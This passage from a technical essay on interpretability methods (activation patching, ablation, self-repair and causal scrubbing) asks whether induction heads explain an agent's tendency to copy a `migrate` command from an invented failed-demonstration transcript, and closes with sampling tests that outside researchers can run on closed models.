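The direction of the patch also affects what the experiment tests. An experimenter can put values from a changed run into the original run and see what breaks, which tests whether a component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. In denoising, the experimenter puts original values into the changed run and sees what recovers, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

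A component can pass one test and fail the other. If a result requires both A and B, breaking either one destroys the result, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the result back, but breaking only one has no effect. Copying may involve both arrangements, since an induction head needs an earlier head to record the preceding token, while several induction heads may each be able to make `migrate` more likely without the others.

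### Restoring the heads

To test sufficiency, the experimenter starts with the failure baseline, in which $L$ is −1.0 and the transcript contains no recorded commands. At the decision token, the experimenter replaces the chosen heads' outputs with those from the transcript with the failed demonstration. Suppose this raises $L$ to 1.3. The heads' outputs alone then reproduce 2.3 of the demonstration's total effect of 3.8, or about 61%.

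This would be good evidence that the heads pass on a preference for `migrate`, but not that they found the command by themselves. Their outputs already depend on all the earlier layers in the run they came from, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out for denoising in general. Restoring only the connections from the previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys would test the standard circuit more directly.

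*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern across several interventions. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it. The results should also hold for new examples. For the workflow, these should include different tools and tasks, not just different version numbers.

### What each explanation predicts

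The table compares three possible causes: exact copying, abstract task heads (such as function vector heads and symbolic induction heads), and deriving the steps again from the goal and the rule. Each column assumes that only one cause is at work.

| Test | Exact copying | Abstract task heads | Steps derived again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the recorded commands | $L$ rises | $L$ rises | Little change |
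| Reword those commands | Most of the rise disappears | Most of the rise remains | Little change |
| Change "up" to "down" after the commands | Little change | Depends on how the heads use the report | $L$ falls sharply |
| Move "down" in front of the commands | $L$ may fall | Depends on how the heads use the report | Little change |
| Ablate induction heads | Most of the rise disappears | Little change | Little change |
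| Ablate function vector heads | Little change | Much of the rise may disappear | Little change |
| Block attention to the recorded commands | Most of the rise disappears | Part of the rise may remain | Little change |

A model that derives the steps again should have a low $L$ after a failure only if it follows the rule. A model that ignores the rule might favor `migrate` by default, but it would then do so in the baseline too.

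The predictions for abstract heads are less specific because some may represent only the task, while others can follow the order of its steps. If the effect persists after both rewording and the ablation of function vector heads, the experimenter should screen separately for concept induction heads and symbolic induction heads before ruling out abstract copying.

### When other components make up the loss

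The compensation that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also occurs in larger models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters made another layer contribute more. This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training, so its compensation can't come from dropout, which an earlier theory had proposed as the cause.

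*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to estimate the compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3. In the invented workflow case, suppose the copying heads directly added 3.0 to $L$. Ablating them lowered $L$ by 2.4, so other components compensated for 0.6.

The compensation can be much larger. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70% from the Hydra experiments. At that rate, removing a direct contribution of 3.0 would lower $L$ by 0.9, and the heads' apparent share of the effect would be 24%. So a small fall in $L$ after ablation is weak evidence against copying unless the experimenter also measures the direct contribution.

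Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation need not involve a backup switching on. A later component may already oppose an earlier one in the intact model, and that opposition fades when the earlier signal disappears. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Instead of removing a signal all at once, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, through 0, halfway between its values for a true and a false statement, to −1, its value for the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the correct answer followed a nearly straight line:

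$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the altered signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of its response to that signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when $\lambda$ is 0. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma_r$. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

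They also point out that zeroing or averaging a signal can correspond to a different $\lambda$ in each prompt. For the workflow, the experimenter could blend the heads' outputs on a record showing `migrate` with their outputs on one showing `rollback`, and measure $L$ at several proportions. A smooth change in $L$ would make it less likely that the result is an artefact of one extreme intervention.

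### Removing too few parts, or the wrong ones

Conversely, a short list of heads may omit some that contribute to copying. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used GPT-2 Small's weights to find groups of heads that write in directions other heads read. One group of 30 contained all five heads that met the usual behavioural test for induction. Replacing the outputs of those five with their averages removed 60.8% of the model's advantage in predicting the second copy of a random sequence. Doing the same to all 30 removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups.

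A share of 63% in the workflow test could therefore mean that other causes explain the remaining 37%, or that the experimenter missed some copying heads. Adding heads to the list in stages would help distinguish these possibilities. But the group of 30 contained about a fifth of GPT-2 Small's heads, and an explanation involving that many heads is less specific than one involving five.

Feed-forward blocks also matter. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. A large effect from a head therefore doesn't rule out an equally important contribution from another part of the model. The result doesn't show that feed-forward units do most of the copying, because a block contains many more units than a head. In the GPT-2 models, removing the strongest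 head had an effect that was weak or indistinguishable from chance, perhaps because several heads do similar work.

In one informal experiment, disabling induction heads increased repetition, the opposite of what the copying explanation would suggest. An independent researcher disabled the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small and counted how often words recurred within short stretches of output. This measure rose by 0.31, but fell by 0.02 when the researcher disabled other heads instead. Repetition was highest with about four induction heads disabled, then declined as the researcher disabled more.

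Disabling the heads changed the most likely next word after "The capital of India is" from "home" to "India". The model wasn't continuing an earlier sequence, because the prompt contains no previous "is". It may still have had other, cruder ways of reusing nearby words. Doan and colleagues found less repetition after removing induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model or the measure. The number of repeated words in free text is therefore a poor substitute for $L$ at the decision token.

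### Testing the account of the circuit

Causal scrubbing tests whether a head works as the standard account claims, while removing the head shows only whether it matters. The experimenter specifies which inputs to a component matter, then replaces the others with values from unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Researchers applied this method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks, using tokens after which induction is often helpful. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from unrelated text raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. Restoring only the inputs that the simple account requires recovered 35% of the lost performance, which corresponds to an error of about 0.194.

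| Part of each head | Input according to the simple account | Lost performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token | 51% |
| Keys | The output of the previous-token head | 79% |
| Values | The tokens at the attended positions | 90% |
| All together | All of these inputs | 35% |

Recovery rose to 86% when the account let the queries and keys use the last three tokens and more of the first-layer heads. The heads were still performing induction, but they used more context than the simple circuit allows.

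The weakest part of the simple account was its assumption that the query contains only `test`. A later report can change a head's relative attention to the recorded commands only through the query. An experimenter can test this route directly by running the failure transcript with the chosen heads' queries at the decision token replaced by those from the success transcript. If $L$ stays the same, the difference in outcome has little effect through those queries. If $L$ rises, the queries had been reducing the preference for `migrate` after a failure.

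A stricter test would replace the heads' attention with a rule that finds the longest exact match and attends to the token after it. If the model still repeated the workflow as strongly, exact matching would be enough to explain the heads' contribution. If it did so only with the original attention, the heads would be using additional information, perhaps including the meaning of the commands.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

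Outside researchers can't ablate or patch heads in a closed model, but they can use the same 12 versions and baselines. If the provider reports probabilities for the likely next tokens, they can calculate $L$ directly. Otherwise, they can sample many replies. If `migrate` appears 188 times and `rollback` 12 times in 200 replies, the estimate of $L$ is $\ln(188/12)$, or about 2.75, with a standard error of

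$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{188}+\frac{1}{12}}\approx0.30$$

Sampling works poorly when one command almost never appears. With one `rollback` in 200 replies, the standard error would be about 1.0, so a precise estimate would need many more samples. If the model reasons before issuing the command, the frequencies reflect that reasoning as well as the choice at the decision token.

Researchers can also replace the recorded commands with a description of what happened, as Gumaan did with failed moves in games. For `migrate`, this would show how much the exact text affects the agent. Increasing the number of identical records from one to three would test whether the agent repeats the command more often when there are more copies, even if they all report a failure.

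These tests can rule out some explanations. If adding the commands has no effect, the model isn't copying them. If rewording them makes no difference, exact matching isn't necessary. If the effect depends on the exact words and hardly changes with the outcome, induction heads are a plausible cause, but other copying mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. If an open model shows the same pattern, researchers could test its heads, but the closed model could still use a different circuit.
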